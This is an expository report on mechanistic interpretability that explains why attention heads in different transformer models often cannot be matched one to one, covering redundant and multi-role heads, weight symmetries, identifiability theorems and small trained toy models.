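# Attention heads that share a function or hold several: why one-to-one matching between models can fail

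## What it means to match attention heads between two models

A transformer language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. The model turns each token into a vector, passes the vectors through a stack of layers and computes a prediction from the result. The layers usually come in pairs of an attention layer, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP layer, which transforms the vector at each position separately. Each attention layer contains several attention heads that work in parallel. Each head determines which positions to copy information from and what information to copy.

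Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to recover the algorithms a trained network has learned, often describe a model head by head. For example, one head might attend to the previous token, while another repeats phrases that occurred earlier. Matching attention heads between two models means determining which heads in one correspond to which heads in the other. The simplest approach pairs each head with one head in the other model. Whether such pairs exist depends on how training divided the work among each model's heads, and the architecture allows many different divisions.

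### What a head computes

A transformer keeps a vector, called the residual stream, at each token position. This vector starts as the token's embedding, and every attention head and MLP layer adds its output to it. Each later layer takes the sum so far as input.

Let the rows of a matrix $X$ hold these vectors for the $n$ tokens of a text. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, lightly simplified, head $h$ first computes an attention pattern:

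$$A_h = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{X\, W_{QK,h}\, X^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

Here $d_h$ is the number of dimensions inside the head. Row $i$ of $A_h$ lists how much position $i$ draws from itself and from each earlier position; later positions get zero, and the weights in a row sum to one. The matrix $W_{QK,h}$, the product of the head's query and key weights, is its QK circuit. A second matrix, $W_{OV,h}$, combines the value and output weights into the OV circuit, which determines what the head moves once it attends. The layer's output is the sum over its heads:

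$$\text{Attn}(X) = \sum_{h} A_h\, X\, W_{OV,h}$$

The attention pattern multiplies $X$ from the left and combines information from different positions, while the OV matrix multiplies it from the right and acts on every position in the same way. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) conclude that which positions a head copies from is separable from what it copies. They also show that adding the heads' separate outputs is equivalent to the usual textbook description, in which the heads' results are concatenated and multiplied by one large matrix.

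Summing the heads' outputs affects matching in two ways. First, the heads in a layer have no natural order. *LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) describes how to renumber them, moving their weights along with them, without changing what the layer computes. Some other changes to the weights also leave the output unchanged. Second, later layers receive only the sum, so training does not directly favor giving each head one function of its own.

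A head typically works in 64 or 128 dimensions, according to Elhage and colleagues, while the residual stream has hundreds in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Two heads can therefore write to separate subspaces (sets of directions in the residual stream) without interfering with each other. But even 64 dimensions are enough for one head to carry more than one kind of message.

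Researchers find out what a head contributes by ablating it and recording what the model then does worse. Ablating a head means removing its output, or replacing it with an average or with the output from another text. Ferrando and colleagues warn that later components sometimes compensate for the loss, so a small effect does not prove that the head contributed nothing.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to rewrite a model's activations (its intermediate vectors) as a sum of a few directions from a large learned list. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) applies sparse autoencoders to whole attention layers, so it doesn't assume that heads are the right units.

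Rewriting a model's activations in terms of a dictionary of directions loses information. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) gives GPT-4 as an example. When the output of a dictionary with 16 million directions replaced GPT-4's activations, it predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of its computing power.

### The induction head as a type

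The best-known kind of head is the induction head. Suppose a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and the word "Mrs" comes up again. An induction head at the second "Mrs" attends to the token that followed the first one and raises the probability of "Dursley". In the small models that Elhage and colleagues analyzed, this depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which writes into each position some information about the token before it. The induction head's QK circuit compares the current token with that information to find the position where they match, and its OV circuit copies the token at that position.

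Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) define induction heads by behaviour alone in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. They feed a model a repeated sequence of random tokens and call a head an induction head if it attends to the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current one (prefix matching) and makes the attended token more likely as output (copying). Because the tokens are random, the head can't be relying on familiar word pairs. They studied 34 models, and induction heads formed in every one with more than one layer.

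Another model therefore has "the same type of head" if some head in it passes the same test, even if that head works differently inside. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence in GPT-2 of a different mechanism, in which an earlier head copies the *position* of the previous occurrence and the induction head shifts that position forward by one. The test also doesn't determine how many heads will pass.

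Attention profiles can also define a type of head. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) takes average attention profiles from heads whose activity resembles human brain responses and uses them as templates. Heads attending to repetition and heads attending to novelty appeared across models, though the number and make-up of the clusters differed. Finding the same types in two models does not determine which individual heads match.

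Researchers match heads between models so that they can reuse what they have learned. A circuit is a set of components that together carry out some task, and finding one takes considerable labour. If its heads have counterparts in another model, the explanation may carry over. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) argue that counterparts matter even between refits, models retrained with the same architecture and data from a different random start, because a circuit that appears in only one training run is a poor basis for claims about safety or about the domain the model was trained on.

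Bar-Shalom and colleagues have a more immediate goal, a monitor that reads attention patterns to detect hallucinations and jailbreaks and also works on unseen models. Matching heads by layer and head number does not help with this. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B both have 32 layers of 32 heads, so each head in one model can be paired with the head at the same position in the other. On the same hallucinated token, an attention score used to detect hallucination had a correlation of 0.04 between paired heads. For head 13 in layer 30, the score was near its maximum in Llama and near zero in Mistral.

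### Four kinds of matching

One-to-one matching pairs each head in one model with exactly one head in the other and uses no head twice. Best-match scoring pairs each head with the most similar head in the other model, and several heads may share the same match. Many-to-many matching uses a table of weights instead of pairs, so one head can correspond in part to several. Subspace matching compares the directions that heads read from or write to instead of whole heads.

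Bali and colleagues use best-match scoring instead of one-to-one matching. For each head, they find the head in the same layer of a refit with the most similar attention patterns, so they don't have to solve for a consistent set of pairs. But if one model has two near-identical heads and the other has only one head like them, both of the two score highly by matching that same head. High best-match scores therefore don't show that a one-to-one matching exists.

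A failed alignment is also hard to interpret. Bar-Shalom and colleagues relabelled the heads of different models into a common order and trained an ordinary classifier on the result. The classifier did worse than their own monitor, whose design makes the order of heads irrelevant. This may be because the true pairs don't exist, or because the relabelling procedure missed them.

### When one job has several heads

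One-to-one matching assumes that each head does one job and that each job is done by one head. Either assumption can fail without the other. Sharkey and colleagues list both failures among the obstacles to decomposing networks, because heads respond to more than one kind of thing and a representation may be spread across separate heads. Both failures occur together under the attention superposition hypothesis, in which a layer has more units of attention than heads and each unit is spread across heads that it shares with other units.

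A function is distributed when several heads perform it, which can happen in quite different ways. In the simplest case, each head performs the whole function. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) starts from the observation that heads specialise in stages during training, while many remain redundant and learn similar representations. Ablating one copy may then have very little effect, because the others still perform the function. If one model has three copies and the other has two, one-to-one matching either leaves a head unmatched or pairs it with an unrelated one. Best-match scoring is enough to establish that the function exists in both models, but moving or disabling the circuit requires finding all the copies, and therefore matching groups of heads.

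Heads can also divide the cases among themselves. In a one-layer model that Elhage and colleagues examined, 10 of 12 heads appeared to be copying to a significant degree, and they sometimes saw heads partly specialise. Some heads handled words that the tokenizer splits when no space precedes them. For example, at the fragment "R", such a head attends back to an earlier " Ralph" and predicts "alph". The copying heads in another model could divide the cases differently. Each would then overlap with several heads of the first model, as in many-to-many matching.

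Telling whether heads duplicate each other or handle different cases of the same job requires varied test texts. A narrow test may cover only the cases one head handles, making it look as if that head does the whole job. A coarse test, such as a general induction score, gives all the heads involved the same label even if they handle different cases. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* cites an investigation of two induction heads in a two-layer model, which found that both heads, not just one, match on longer stretches of preceding text.

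Heads are hardest to match when no single head performs the function alone. Elhage and colleagues describe a limitation of single heads that can lead to this arrangement. A head that promotes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because where it attends and what it writes are separate factors. Two heads together can avoid this. Suppose one head attends to "keep" with weight 0.9 from "in" and 0.3 from "at", and pushes "mind" over "bay" in proportion to that weight. Another attends to "keep" with weight 0.6 from both words and pushes "bay" over "mind" in the same proportion. Each head alone promotes the same word after both "in" and "at", but their sum correctly favours "mind" by 0.3 after "in" and "bay" by 0.3 after "at".

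A different model might reach the same totals with one head for "in" and one for "at". Comparing heads pair by pair would then find only poor matches, and a table of weights built from those comparisons would have the same problem. The comparison has to use each group's summed output, or the subspace the group writes into. An induction head and its previous-token head also need each other, but one can look for a counterpart to each because they sit in different layers and each has a job that can be described on its own.

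### When one head has several jobs

A multi-role head does unrelated jobs in different contexts. This works better than doing them in the same context because the attention weights in a row sum to one, so two jobs that need different source tokens compete for weight when both are needed at the same position.

However, a head that appears to have several roles may not have them. In a model with 13 billion parameters, Olsson and colleagues found a head that attends from a sentence in one language to the corresponding word in another. Another head sorts lines such as "June grape" and "blue pear" by their pattern, placing about 65% of its attention on correct earlier examples. Both heads also pass the random-token test for induction, so a catalogue of behaviours would list two roles for each.

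The researchers suggest that a single algorithm may produce both. The head would find something earlier that resembles the present context and complete the sequence by analogy, and literal copying would be the special case where the resemblance is exact. They also say that a head may copy literally when it reads token information directly and behave more abstractly when it reads the output of earlier layers. Their examples are anecdotal, and the translation head scores only 0.20 on copying, compared with 0.89 for a head chosen for literal copying, so the common algorithm remains a conjecture.

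The two readings call for different kinds of matching. If the head has one general job, it can still have a single counterpart, and one-to-one matching may succeed as long as the comparison covers enough kinds of text. A comparison that uses only repeated random tokens might pair the translation head with a head that only copies.

If the jobs are unrelated, they may be in two different heads in the other model, so no single partner will match everything the head does. Many-to-many matching can record a partial correspondence with both heads, but its weights do not show which part of the head corresponds to which partner. Subspace matching can show this if the jobs use different directions, but it needs a way to find those directions. Sparse autoencoders do not settle the choice because, as Sharkey and colleagues point out, the directions they find depend on their training data.

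## What the mathematics of attention fixes and leaves free

Some changes to an attention layer's weights leave its output the same on every input. Most of these changes keep each head recognisable, so they don't prevent one-to-one matching. But when two heads in a layer have the same attention pattern, content can move from one to the other without changing the layer's output, so the way it is divided between them is arbitrary.

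### Changes that keep every head intact

The heads in a layer have no fixed order, so a matching procedure has to find which heads correspond, but each head still has exactly one counterpart.

The weights inside a head have more freedom. In the QK circuit $W_{QK} = W_Q W_K^{\top}$, the query matrix $W_Q$ and the key matrix $W_K$ each have $d_h$ columns. For any invertible $d_h \times d_h$ matrix $U$,

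$$(W_Q U)(W_K U^{-\top})^{\top} = W_Q\, U U^{-1} W_K^{\top} = W_Q W_K^{\top}.$$

The value and output weights can be changed in the same way without affecting what the head computes. Two copies of one head can therefore have completely different query weights, and comparing the raw weights would not show that they are the same head. Comparing $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$ avoids this problem because these changes leave both products the same.

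Many current language models use rotary position encoding, which rotates the query and key vectors by angles that depend on the token's position. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) shows that this encoding removes most of the freedom on the QK side. The rotation comes between $W_Q$ and $W_K$, so a change of basis cancels only if it commutes with the rotation. This leaves a rotation and a rescaling in each of $d_h/2$ planes. In a head with 64 dimensions, that is 64 free numbers instead of 4,096. The QK circuit also becomes a family of matrices, one for each distance between two tokens, so a comparison has to cover all of them.

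Another symmetry involves the whole model. In networks that use RMSNorm, one can rotate the residual stream together with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it. Each head keeps its attention patterns, but its circuits are written in different coordinates. We have no reason to expect two refits to share coordinates, so directly comparing their weights or subspaces means little until their residual streams are aligned.

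None of these changes mixes two heads. Some alignment methods can, because they treat the projections of all heads as one large matrix and reorder its rows freely, so a new head may receive rows from several old ones. Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues (2025) call this head contamination in *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release*. The resulting layer no longer computes the same function, because each head applies the softmax to its own attention scores, and moving even one query-key dimension to another head changes the scores of both before the softmax. Rinaldi and colleagues prove that reordering whole heads and then the dimensions inside each head preserves the layer's function.

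The boundaries between heads are therefore real on the QK side. The OV side has no softmax of its own, and whether a boundary exists there depends on the attention patterns.

### Moving content between heads with the same pattern

Suppose two heads have the same attention pattern $A$ on every input, and let $W_1$ and $W_2$ be their OV matrices. Add any matrix $M$ to the first and subtract it from the second:

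$$A X (W_1 + M) + A X (W_2 - M) = A X W_1 + A X W_2$$

The output stays the same because it depends only on the sum $W_1 + W_2$. The only restriction is that each new matrix must have rank at most $d_h$, because a head's OV matrix is the product of a matrix with $d_h$ columns and a matrix with $d_h$ rows. A head can therefore read from at most $d_h$ independent directions and write to at most $d_h$.

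Take heads of dimension 2. A rank-1 matrix $E = r w^{\top}$ measures how far a vector points along the direction $r$ and writes that amount along the direction $w$. Let there be four such pieces, with all the reading directions perpendicular to one another, all the writing directions likewise, and every direction of length one. $E_1$ carries whether the attended token is a name, $E_2$ whether it is a number, $E_3$ whether it is French and $E_4$ whether it stands inside a quotation. In one model, the heads are

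$$W_1 = E_1 + E_2, \qquad W_2 = E_3 + E_4.$$

Choosing $M = E_3 - E_2$ gives a second model with the same output:

$$W_1' = E_1 + E_3, \qquad W_2' = E_2 + E_4.$$

All four matrices have rank 2, so each fits in a head. Moving $E_3$ into the first head without sending anything back would give that head rank 3, which exceeds the limit of 2.

Each head of the first model now shares exactly one of its two pieces with each head of the second. The cosine similarity between their OV matrices is 0.5 for all four pairs, so neither pairing is better than the other. A comparison of attention patterns, such as the best-match scoring that Bali and colleagues use, would give every pair a perfect score. It would correctly show that all the heads attend to the same positions, but it would not detect that no head in one model moves the same information as any head in the other.

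The pieces don't have to stay whole either. The following split also has the same sum, and both matrices have rank 2:

$$W_1'' = \tfrac12 (r_1+r_3)(w_1+w_3)^{\top} + \tfrac12 (r_2+r_4)(w_2+w_4)^{\top}$$

$$W_2'' = \tfrac12 (r_1-r_3)(w_1-w_3)^{\top} + \tfrac12 (r_2-r_4)(w_2-w_4)^{\top}$$

Here the first head writes half of the information about names where it belongs and an equal amount of it where information about French belongs. The second head supplies the missing half and cancels the misplaced part. Ablating either head would disturb all four jobs, and a researcher who studied only one head could not describe its function simply.

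Heads with spare rank have still more freedom. If $E_1$ were the only job, one head could do all of it, each could do half, or one could write three times $E_1$ while the other subtracted twice $E_1$. All these splits give the same prediction loss, so the split a model ends up with depends on its random starting weights, the optimiser and any penalty on large weights. This freedom shows up in the small trained models in the next section.

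Two such models have the same sum of OV matrices over the heads that share an attention pattern, so those heads have to be matched as a group.

### Why different patterns remove the freedom

If the second head has a different pattern $B$, the same move changes the layer's output by

$$(A - B)\, X M.$$

The move leaves the output unchanged only if this remainder is zero on every input. Tran and colleagues prove that heads with different, nonzero QK circuits are linearly independent, meaning that if their outputs sum to zero on every input, all their OV matrices must be zero. Any such move between these heads therefore changes the output on some input.

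Suppose two attention layers compute the same function, the query, key, value and output matrices of every head have full rank $d_h$, and no two heads in the same layer share a QK circuit. Then the layers have the same number of heads, and the heads match one to one, differing only in their order and in changes of basis that don't affect what a head computes. An earlier paper proved this for attention without position encoding, and Tran and colleagues extend it to rotary encoding.

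A recovery method in *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (Kim and Kim, 2026) helps show why the heads cannot replace one another. The paper considers one attention layer without position encoding, whose output at the last position is a single number. A learner can feed the layer any vectors but sees only that number, which is a sum over all the heads.

The learner enters one test vector followed by $m$ copies of another vector. Head $h$ then gives the test vector the weight

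$$\frac{r_h}{m + r_h},$$

where $r_h$ is the exponential of the difference between the two vectors' attention scores. As $m$ grows, the weight falls along a curve that depends on the head. With 1, 4 and 10 copies, a head with $r_h = 1$ gives the test vector weights of 1/2, 1/5 and 1/11. A head with $r_h = 4$ gives it 4/5, 1/2 and 2/7. No fixed multiple of one curve equals the other, so content moved between these heads would show up for some number of copies.

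The learner can solve for the separate contributions of $H$ heads from the outputs for $2H$ values of $m$. It then repeats this with other test vectors, and with sums of those vectors to establish which contributions come from the same head. This recovers every head's QK circuit and what the head adds to the output. The whole procedure takes exactly $4Hd^2 - 2H + 1$ queries, where $d$ is the dimension of the input vectors, and succeeds with probability one if the calculations are exact.

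Heads that share a QK circuit produce the same curve, so the learner can recover only the sum of their contributions. Kim and Kim therefore merge such heads and drop any group whose sum is zero before defining what the learner must recover. They also prove that the outputs on all three-vector inputs are enough to determine the merged heads.

### When patterns are merely close

Two heads in a trained model are unlikely to have exactly the same QK circuit, but their attention patterns can still be very close on ordinary text. For example, two previous-token heads might put weights of 0.95 and 0.93 on the previous token and divide the rest among the same few others. If the moved matrix $M$ writes vectors of length at most one, moving it from one head to the other changes the output by a vector of length at most about 0.04, which may have little effect on later layers. The freedom to move $M$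 therefore shrinks gradually as the patterns diverge, and distinct QK circuits alone do not make the division of labour between two heads stable.

Kim and Kim construct a pair of heads with nearly the same QK circuit and exactly opposite values, so the heads' outputs almost cancel on every input of limited size. A second pair, built the same way around a quite different QK circuit, also almost cancels. If the outputs are observed with a small error, no method can determine from them which pair the model contains. Two layers can therefore compute nearly the same function with heads that do not resemble each other. A trained model has no obvious reason to contain such a useless pair, but the example rules out any general guarantee that similar outputs imply similar heads.

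Their experiments show the same sensitivity in less contrived cases. They drew layers at random, with input dimensions up to 128 and up to eight heads, and recovered every head when the outputs had 180 digits. When they rounded the outputs to ordinary 64-bit numbers, recovery with input dimension 3 succeeded in 99 of 100 runs for two heads, one of 100 for four heads and none for eight. Another algorithm might tolerate rounding better, since part of the difficulty is in solving for the curves.

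### Whether language models meet the assumptions

Tran and colleagues say that their conditions on rank and distinct QK circuits hold almost surely. This is true of weights drawn at random, but trained weights are not. The redundancy among trained heads that Sagitova and colleagues describe suggests that nearly identical QK circuits may be common, even if exactly identical ones are not.

Both proofs also require the layers to agree on all possible input vectors. In a language model, an attention layer receives only the residual stream vectors that texts produce. If two heads attend differently only on vectors that never occur, they have distinct QK circuits, but moving content between them doesn't change what the model does.

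Tran and colleagues state their theorem for attention over all tokens, but most language models attend only to the current and earlier ones. This difference doesn't affect Kim and Kim's result, because they use only the output at the last position, which attends to every token in either case. However, their layer has no position encoding, and its inputs can be any real vectors, while a language model accepts only tokens from its vocabulary.

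Both results describe heads within a single attention layer, although Kim and Kim also cover an attention layer followed by a simple feed-forward network. According to Tran and colleagues, no existing work fully describes the symmetries across the layers of a deep model. One model might perform a function in layer 5 that another performs in layer 6 or in an MLP layer.

For comparing separately trained models, the theorems' most important condition is that the two layers compute the same function. Layers from separate training runs do not meet this condition, even when the models predict text equally well. The theorems therefore show that the boundaries between heads are not arbitrary within one model, as long as the heads' attention patterns differ, but they do not guarantee that a second training run would produce the same boundaries. Experiments on aligning and merging separately trained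 models, discussed later in this report, test this more directly.

### One head with several roles

Even where a head is the same in two models, it may have more than one job. In *HeadVis*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) explain why heads are better able to do this than MLP neurons. A neuron has one output direction. If it responds to both dates and French words, it writes a vector in the same direction for both, and only the length can differ. Later layers therefore need other neurons to tell dates from French words. Spreading the distinction over several neurons in this way is called superposition.

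A head's output direction depends on what it reads. In the example above, the head with $W_1 = E_1 + E_2$ writes along $w_1$ when it attends to a name and along $w_2$ when it attends to a number. A later component that reads only $w_1$ receives the output for names but not the output for numbers, and no other head is needed to separate them. The QK circuit can be divided similarly. If $W_{QK}$ is the sum of two parts that respond to different query directions, one part can set the attention scores in one context and the other part in another. Both roles have to share the head's limited rank.

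One head can therefore have several roles with or without superposition. Luger and colleagues have not determined whether superposition is involved in their main example, a head with three unrelated behaviours, described in a later section.

The recovery theorems are consistent with all of this because they identify heads, not jobs, and so recover a multi-role head as one head with all its roles. Luger and colleagues would like to see someone replace a multi-role head with several heads that each isolate one behaviour, and check that together they replicate its output. Linear independence implies that if the new heads' QK circuits all differ from one another and from the original's, their sum cannot equal the original head on every possible input. The replacement could still be accurate on the inputs that texts produce, which is all that training requires. One model can therefore have a single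 head where another has three, and the two models can behave almost identically.

### How many tasks a few heads can support

Sharing a head is harder when both tasks apply to the same input. In *Attention-based representations for multi-task computation*, Hsu and Xu (2026) examine a simple case where a layer must turn a list of $n$ whole numbers between 1 and $M$ into a vector. One linear classifier must read the smallest number from this vector, and another must read the largest.

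A single head is enough for either task alone. The difficulty with doing both comes from the attention weights. If a head gives larger numbers more weight, the smallest number contributes little, and a classifier can find it only if its value vector stands out from those of the larger numbers. If the head gives smaller numbers more weight, the largest number has the same problem. However one assigns the weights, a classical theorem on sequences guarantees about $\sqrt{M}$ numbers along which they steadily rise or steadily fall (or stay equal). Many value vectors must therefore stand out, and that requires many dimensions or fine precision. Hsu and Xu prove that

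$$d\,(1 + p + \log_2 \ell) \;\ge\; \min\left\{\left\lfloor 1+\sqrt{M-1}\right\rfloor,\ \left\lfloor \tfrac{n-1}{2}\right\rfloor\right\},$$

where $d$ is now the dimension of the value vectors, $p$ the number of binary digits after the point and $\ell$ the greatest length a value vector may have. The left side is roughly the number of bits in one value vector. Two heads can do both tasks with whole-number entries and only about $8 \ln M$ dimensions each. For long lists, a single head needs exponentially more dimensions or precision than that.

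This limit is weak for heads of realistic size. A value vector with 64 entries of 16 bits has 1,024 bits, so the theorem rules out such a head only when the numbers range over more than a million values and the list has more than 2,000 entries. The theorem also applies only when the head's output is read linearly. A single head followed by a neural network can approximate almost any function if the head's dimension or precision is high enough.

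A single attention head followed by a linear classifier also can't compute whether two input bits differ (exclusive-or, or XOR), whatever its dimension or precision. On the inputs 00 and 11, the head outputs the value vectors $v_0$ and $v_1$. On 01 and 10, it outputs a weighted average of the two, which lies on the line segment between them. A linear classifier that puts both ends of a segment on one side puts every point between them there too, so it can't separate 01 and 10 from 00 and 11.

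Two heads solve the problem. Suppose the first head gives each 1 nine times the attention weight of a 0, and writes 1 for each 1 and 0 for each 0. Its output is 0 for two 0s, 0.9 for a mixed pair and 1 for two 1s. The second head gives each 0 nine times the attention weight of a 1, and writes −1 for each 1 and 0 for each 0. Its outputs for the same three cases are 0, −0.1 and −1. The two heads' outputs sum to 0, 0.8 and 0, so only mixed pairs exceed a threshold of 0.4.

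Hsu and Xu extend this to $n$ bits, where the task is to tell whether the number of ones is odd. If a polynomial of degree $D$ reads the summed output of $H$ heads, the task requires

$$D \times H \ge n,$$

and they construct layers that reach this limit for every combination of $D$ and $H$. For 12 bits, twelve heads are enough for a linear reader, four for a cubic one and a single head for a polynomial of degree 12. Fewer heads can do the same task if whatever reads their output does more of the work. If the later layers of a language model play the part of the polynomial, a model with four heads on this task and a model with twelve could give identical answers, and at least eight of the twelve would have no partner in a one-to-one matching.

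## Small models whose correct computation is known

If an attention head in a language model does nothing recognisable, it may have several roles, it may hold part of a distributed function, or the researcher may be looking for the wrong pieces. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?*, a study from the machine-learning conference ICML, points out that these explanations are hard to tell apart in language models because nobody knows which computations the model ought to contain. In a small model trained on an artificial task, the researcher knows what a correct solution must compute. The researcher may still not know how the model reaches the right answers, and the makers of an early toy model misunderstood how it worked.

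### Skip trigrams and a withdrawn claim

In 2023, researchers at Anthropic trained small attention-only models on a simplified version of the "keep … in mind" problem described earlier. The text consists of random integers, except for a few rules. For example, if a 0 has appeared earlier, 6 comes after 1, 7 after 2 and 8 after 3. A rule like this, in which an earlier token and the current token determine the next one, is a skip trigram.

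As in that problem, a single head attending back to the 0 can't produce 6 after a 1 and 7 after a 2. Yet the models learned more rules than they had heads, and the heads' outputs reinforced and cancelled each other. The researchers took this as a case of attention superposition.

They withdrew that reading in July 2023, after working out the algorithm in a model with two heads. The lookup head reads the current token and promotes the answer that would be right if a 0 had come before, so it promotes 6 at every 1. The cancelling head attends to a 0 if the text contains one, and leaves the lookup head's answer unchanged. If there is no 0, it writes the exact opposite of the lookup head's output, so the two sum to zero.

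Two heads can handle many such rules if they have enough dimensions to keep the tokens apart. Each head also has a single job that is easy to describe. The rules had looked spread out because the researchers counted rules, while the work was actually divided into looking up and checking. Ablating either head would break every rule, so a researcher relying on that test might again conclude that the heads share ten or twenty small jobs. The heads of two models that both used this algorithm would match one to one.

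The withdrawal covered only the example, not the hypothesis. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues report that Anthropic's interpretability team made attention superposition a priority, partly because a toy model demonstrated attention features in superposition.

### Four signals and two heads

Other researchers then reversed the problem in a task they called "OV-coherent". The current token is always the same, but what a head should write about one earlier token depends on another earlier token. Each text contains two signals, each of them 1, 2, 3 or 4, along with irrelevant tokens, and ends in a 0. At the 0, the model must give one of ten answers, one for each possible pair of signals (a signal may occur twice).

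A trained model with two heads got every answer right. Each head attends almost entirely to one signal and has a strict order of preference:

| Head | Attends to the first of these that is present |
|---|---|
| A | 2, then 3, then 4, then 1 |
| B | 1, then 4, then 3, then 2 |

Suppose the text contains 3 and 4. Head A attends to the 3, which rules out a 2, so it promotes only the pairs 3-1, 3-3 and 3-4. Head B attends to the 4, which rules out a 1, so it promotes 4-2, 4-3 and 4-4. Only the pair of 3 and 4 gets support from both heads. Each head's output carries information about a token the head is not attending to, and the answer appears only in the sum of the two outputs.

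A published objection to reading this as ten jobs in two heads is that one head with four dimensions can do the whole task. The head attends equally to both signals. Each signal gives 3 points to its own double and 2 points to every other pair that contains it. With 3 and 4 in the text, the correct pair gets 4 points, the doubles 3-3 and 4-4 get 3 each, and no other pair gets more than 2. With two 3s, the double gets 6 points and its nearest rivals get 4. The head only has to store sixteen links between signals and pairs, which fit in a small matrix, so it doesn't need ten separate mechanisms. The second part of the objection is that spreading a job over several heads is not superposition unless the layer holds more units than it has room for. One of the model's makers later agreed with the objection.

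Two-head models with ample dimensions did not learn the simple solution, and most learned the opposite orders of preference. In some models with fewer than three dimensions per head, both heads attended to the same tokens in different amounts. The experiment is still relevant to matching because a single-head model, a model with opposite preferences and a model with split attention can all give the same ten answers. Head A has no counterpart in the single-head model, although that model computes everything head A helps to compute.

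A *gated attention block* is meant to separate work that several heads share. Its designers first trained a one-layer model with four heads on five skip trigrams. They counted a skip trigram as belonging to a head if the model still gave the right answer whichever of the other heads they removed. Four of the skip trigrams belonged to single heads, and the fifth was spread over all four heads. They then trained a replacement layer with eight heads to reproduce the original layer's output. Each head in the replacement has a gate, a number between 0 and 1 for each pair of positions, which can shut off the flow of information between them. Training penalised the layer for opening several heads' gates on the same pair. In the trained replacement, each of the five skip trigrams belonged to a single head.

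The penalty favours that result, and doubling the number of heads makes room for it. The designers did not closely compare the block with an ordinary eight-head layer or with a gated layer that had no penalty. They also did not check in detail whether the replacement works internally as the original does. One head per rule is a possible description of these models, but the lookup and cancelling heads are a reason not to assume that the original model worked that way.

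### Heads that work by subtraction

Linear regression is a cleaner case because the best prediction has a formula. He, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, trained one-layer attention models on sequences of examples. Each example pairs an input vector $x_\ell$ with a number $y_\ell$, which is a linear function of $x_\ell$ plus some noise. The sequence ends with a new input $x_q$, whose number the model must predict. The linear function changes from sequence to sequence, so the model has to infer it from the examples.

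Training sorted the heads into two groups. A positive head attends more to examples whose inputs resemble the new one, and adds their numbers to the prediction. A negative head attends more to examples that do *not* resemble the new input, and subtracts their numbers. Let $s_\ell = x_\ell \cdot x_q$ be the similarity of example $\ell$ to the new input, $\bar s$ its average and $\bar y$ the average of the $L$ numbers. When the heads' preferences are weak, with strength $\omega$, the weighted averages they compute are approximately

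$$\text{positive: } \bar y + \omega G, \qquad \text{negative: } \bar y - \omega G, \qquad G = \frac1L \sum_\ell (s_\ell - \bar s)\, y_\ell .$$

Each head alone produces mostly the average $\bar y$, which does not depend on the new input. Subtracting one head's output from the other's removes the average and leaves $2\omega G$. $G$ is proportional to the prediction from one step of gradient descent on the examples, with a correction for the average similarity. He et al. found that models with two or more heads approximate this predictor and do strictly better than a model with one.

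They also found that all the heads' preferences end up at nearly the same strength, and that the amounts the heads write sum to about zero. These conditions don't determine how many heads are positive. One four-head model could have two positive and two negative heads, while another could have one positive head that writes three times as strongly as each of its three negative heads. Both would compute a multiple of $G$, but any one-to-one matching between them would have to pair a positive head with a negative one. Heads in the same group also have nearly the same attention pattern, so content can move between them as the previous section described.

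In another experiment, He and colleagues had the model predict several numbers at once, each a separate regression task. When the model had plenty of heads, they saw heads devoted to single tasks, but when heads were scarce, single heads served several tasks, which they call superposition.

A small calculation shows how a head can be positive for one task and negative for another. Suppose task 1 depends on one set of inputs and task 2 on another. Let $U$ and $V$ be the versions of $G$ that use only the similarity on the first and on the second set. Three heads are then enough:

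| Head | Attends to examples that are, on task 1's inputs | and, on task 2's inputs | Average it computes |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | similar | similar | $\bar y + \omega U + \omega V$ |
| Q | similar | dissimilar | $\bar y + \omega U - \omega V$ |
| R | dissimilar | dissimilar | $\bar y - \omega U - \omega V$ |

For task 1, the layer writes Q minus R, which is $2\omega U$. For task 2, it writes P minus Q, which is $2\omega V$. Head Q is added for task 1 and subtracted for task 2. Using a separate pair of heads for each task would take four heads, and Q would partly resemble one head in each pair.

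### Sharpening one head can hurt the rest

Heads can also depend on each other when they all seem to do the same thing. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer attention-only models with eight heads in each layer. Each sequence shows two handwritten characters with their labels, then a third character from the same class as one of them. The model must give the third character's label. The 12,800 classes keep the same labels throughout training.

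By the end of training, heads in the second layer attend from the last character to its correct label and copy it. This relies partly on memory, since the heads attend to the correct label even when the sequence pairs it with the wrong character. Averaged over many sequences, all eight heads look alike, and their attention to the correct label levels off at about 0.8. But their patterns can differ considerably on individual sequences.

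To find out why training doesn't push the 0.8 towards 1, Singh and colleagues sharpened single heads by lowering the softmax temperature, which concentrates attention on the highest-scoring tokens. A sharpened head did better with all other second-layer heads switched off, but with all heads active, sharpening one often made the whole model do worse. They suggest, in what they call a somewhat speculative explanation, that eight heads with eight dimensions each may be holding thousands of character-label links in superposition.

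Ordinary voting could produce the same effect. Suppose that on some sequence one head gives the correct label a weight of 0.4 and the wrong one 0.6, while another gives them 0.7 and 0.3. The sum favours the correct label by 1.1 to 0.9. If sharpening changes the first head's weights to 0.1 and 0.9, the sum favours the wrong label by 1.2 to 0.8. The correct result could therefore depend on the heads' weights staying spread out even if the heads are imperfect copies of one function, without any superposition. Under either explanation, comparing average attention patterns would give all eight heads equally good matches and miss how they differ.

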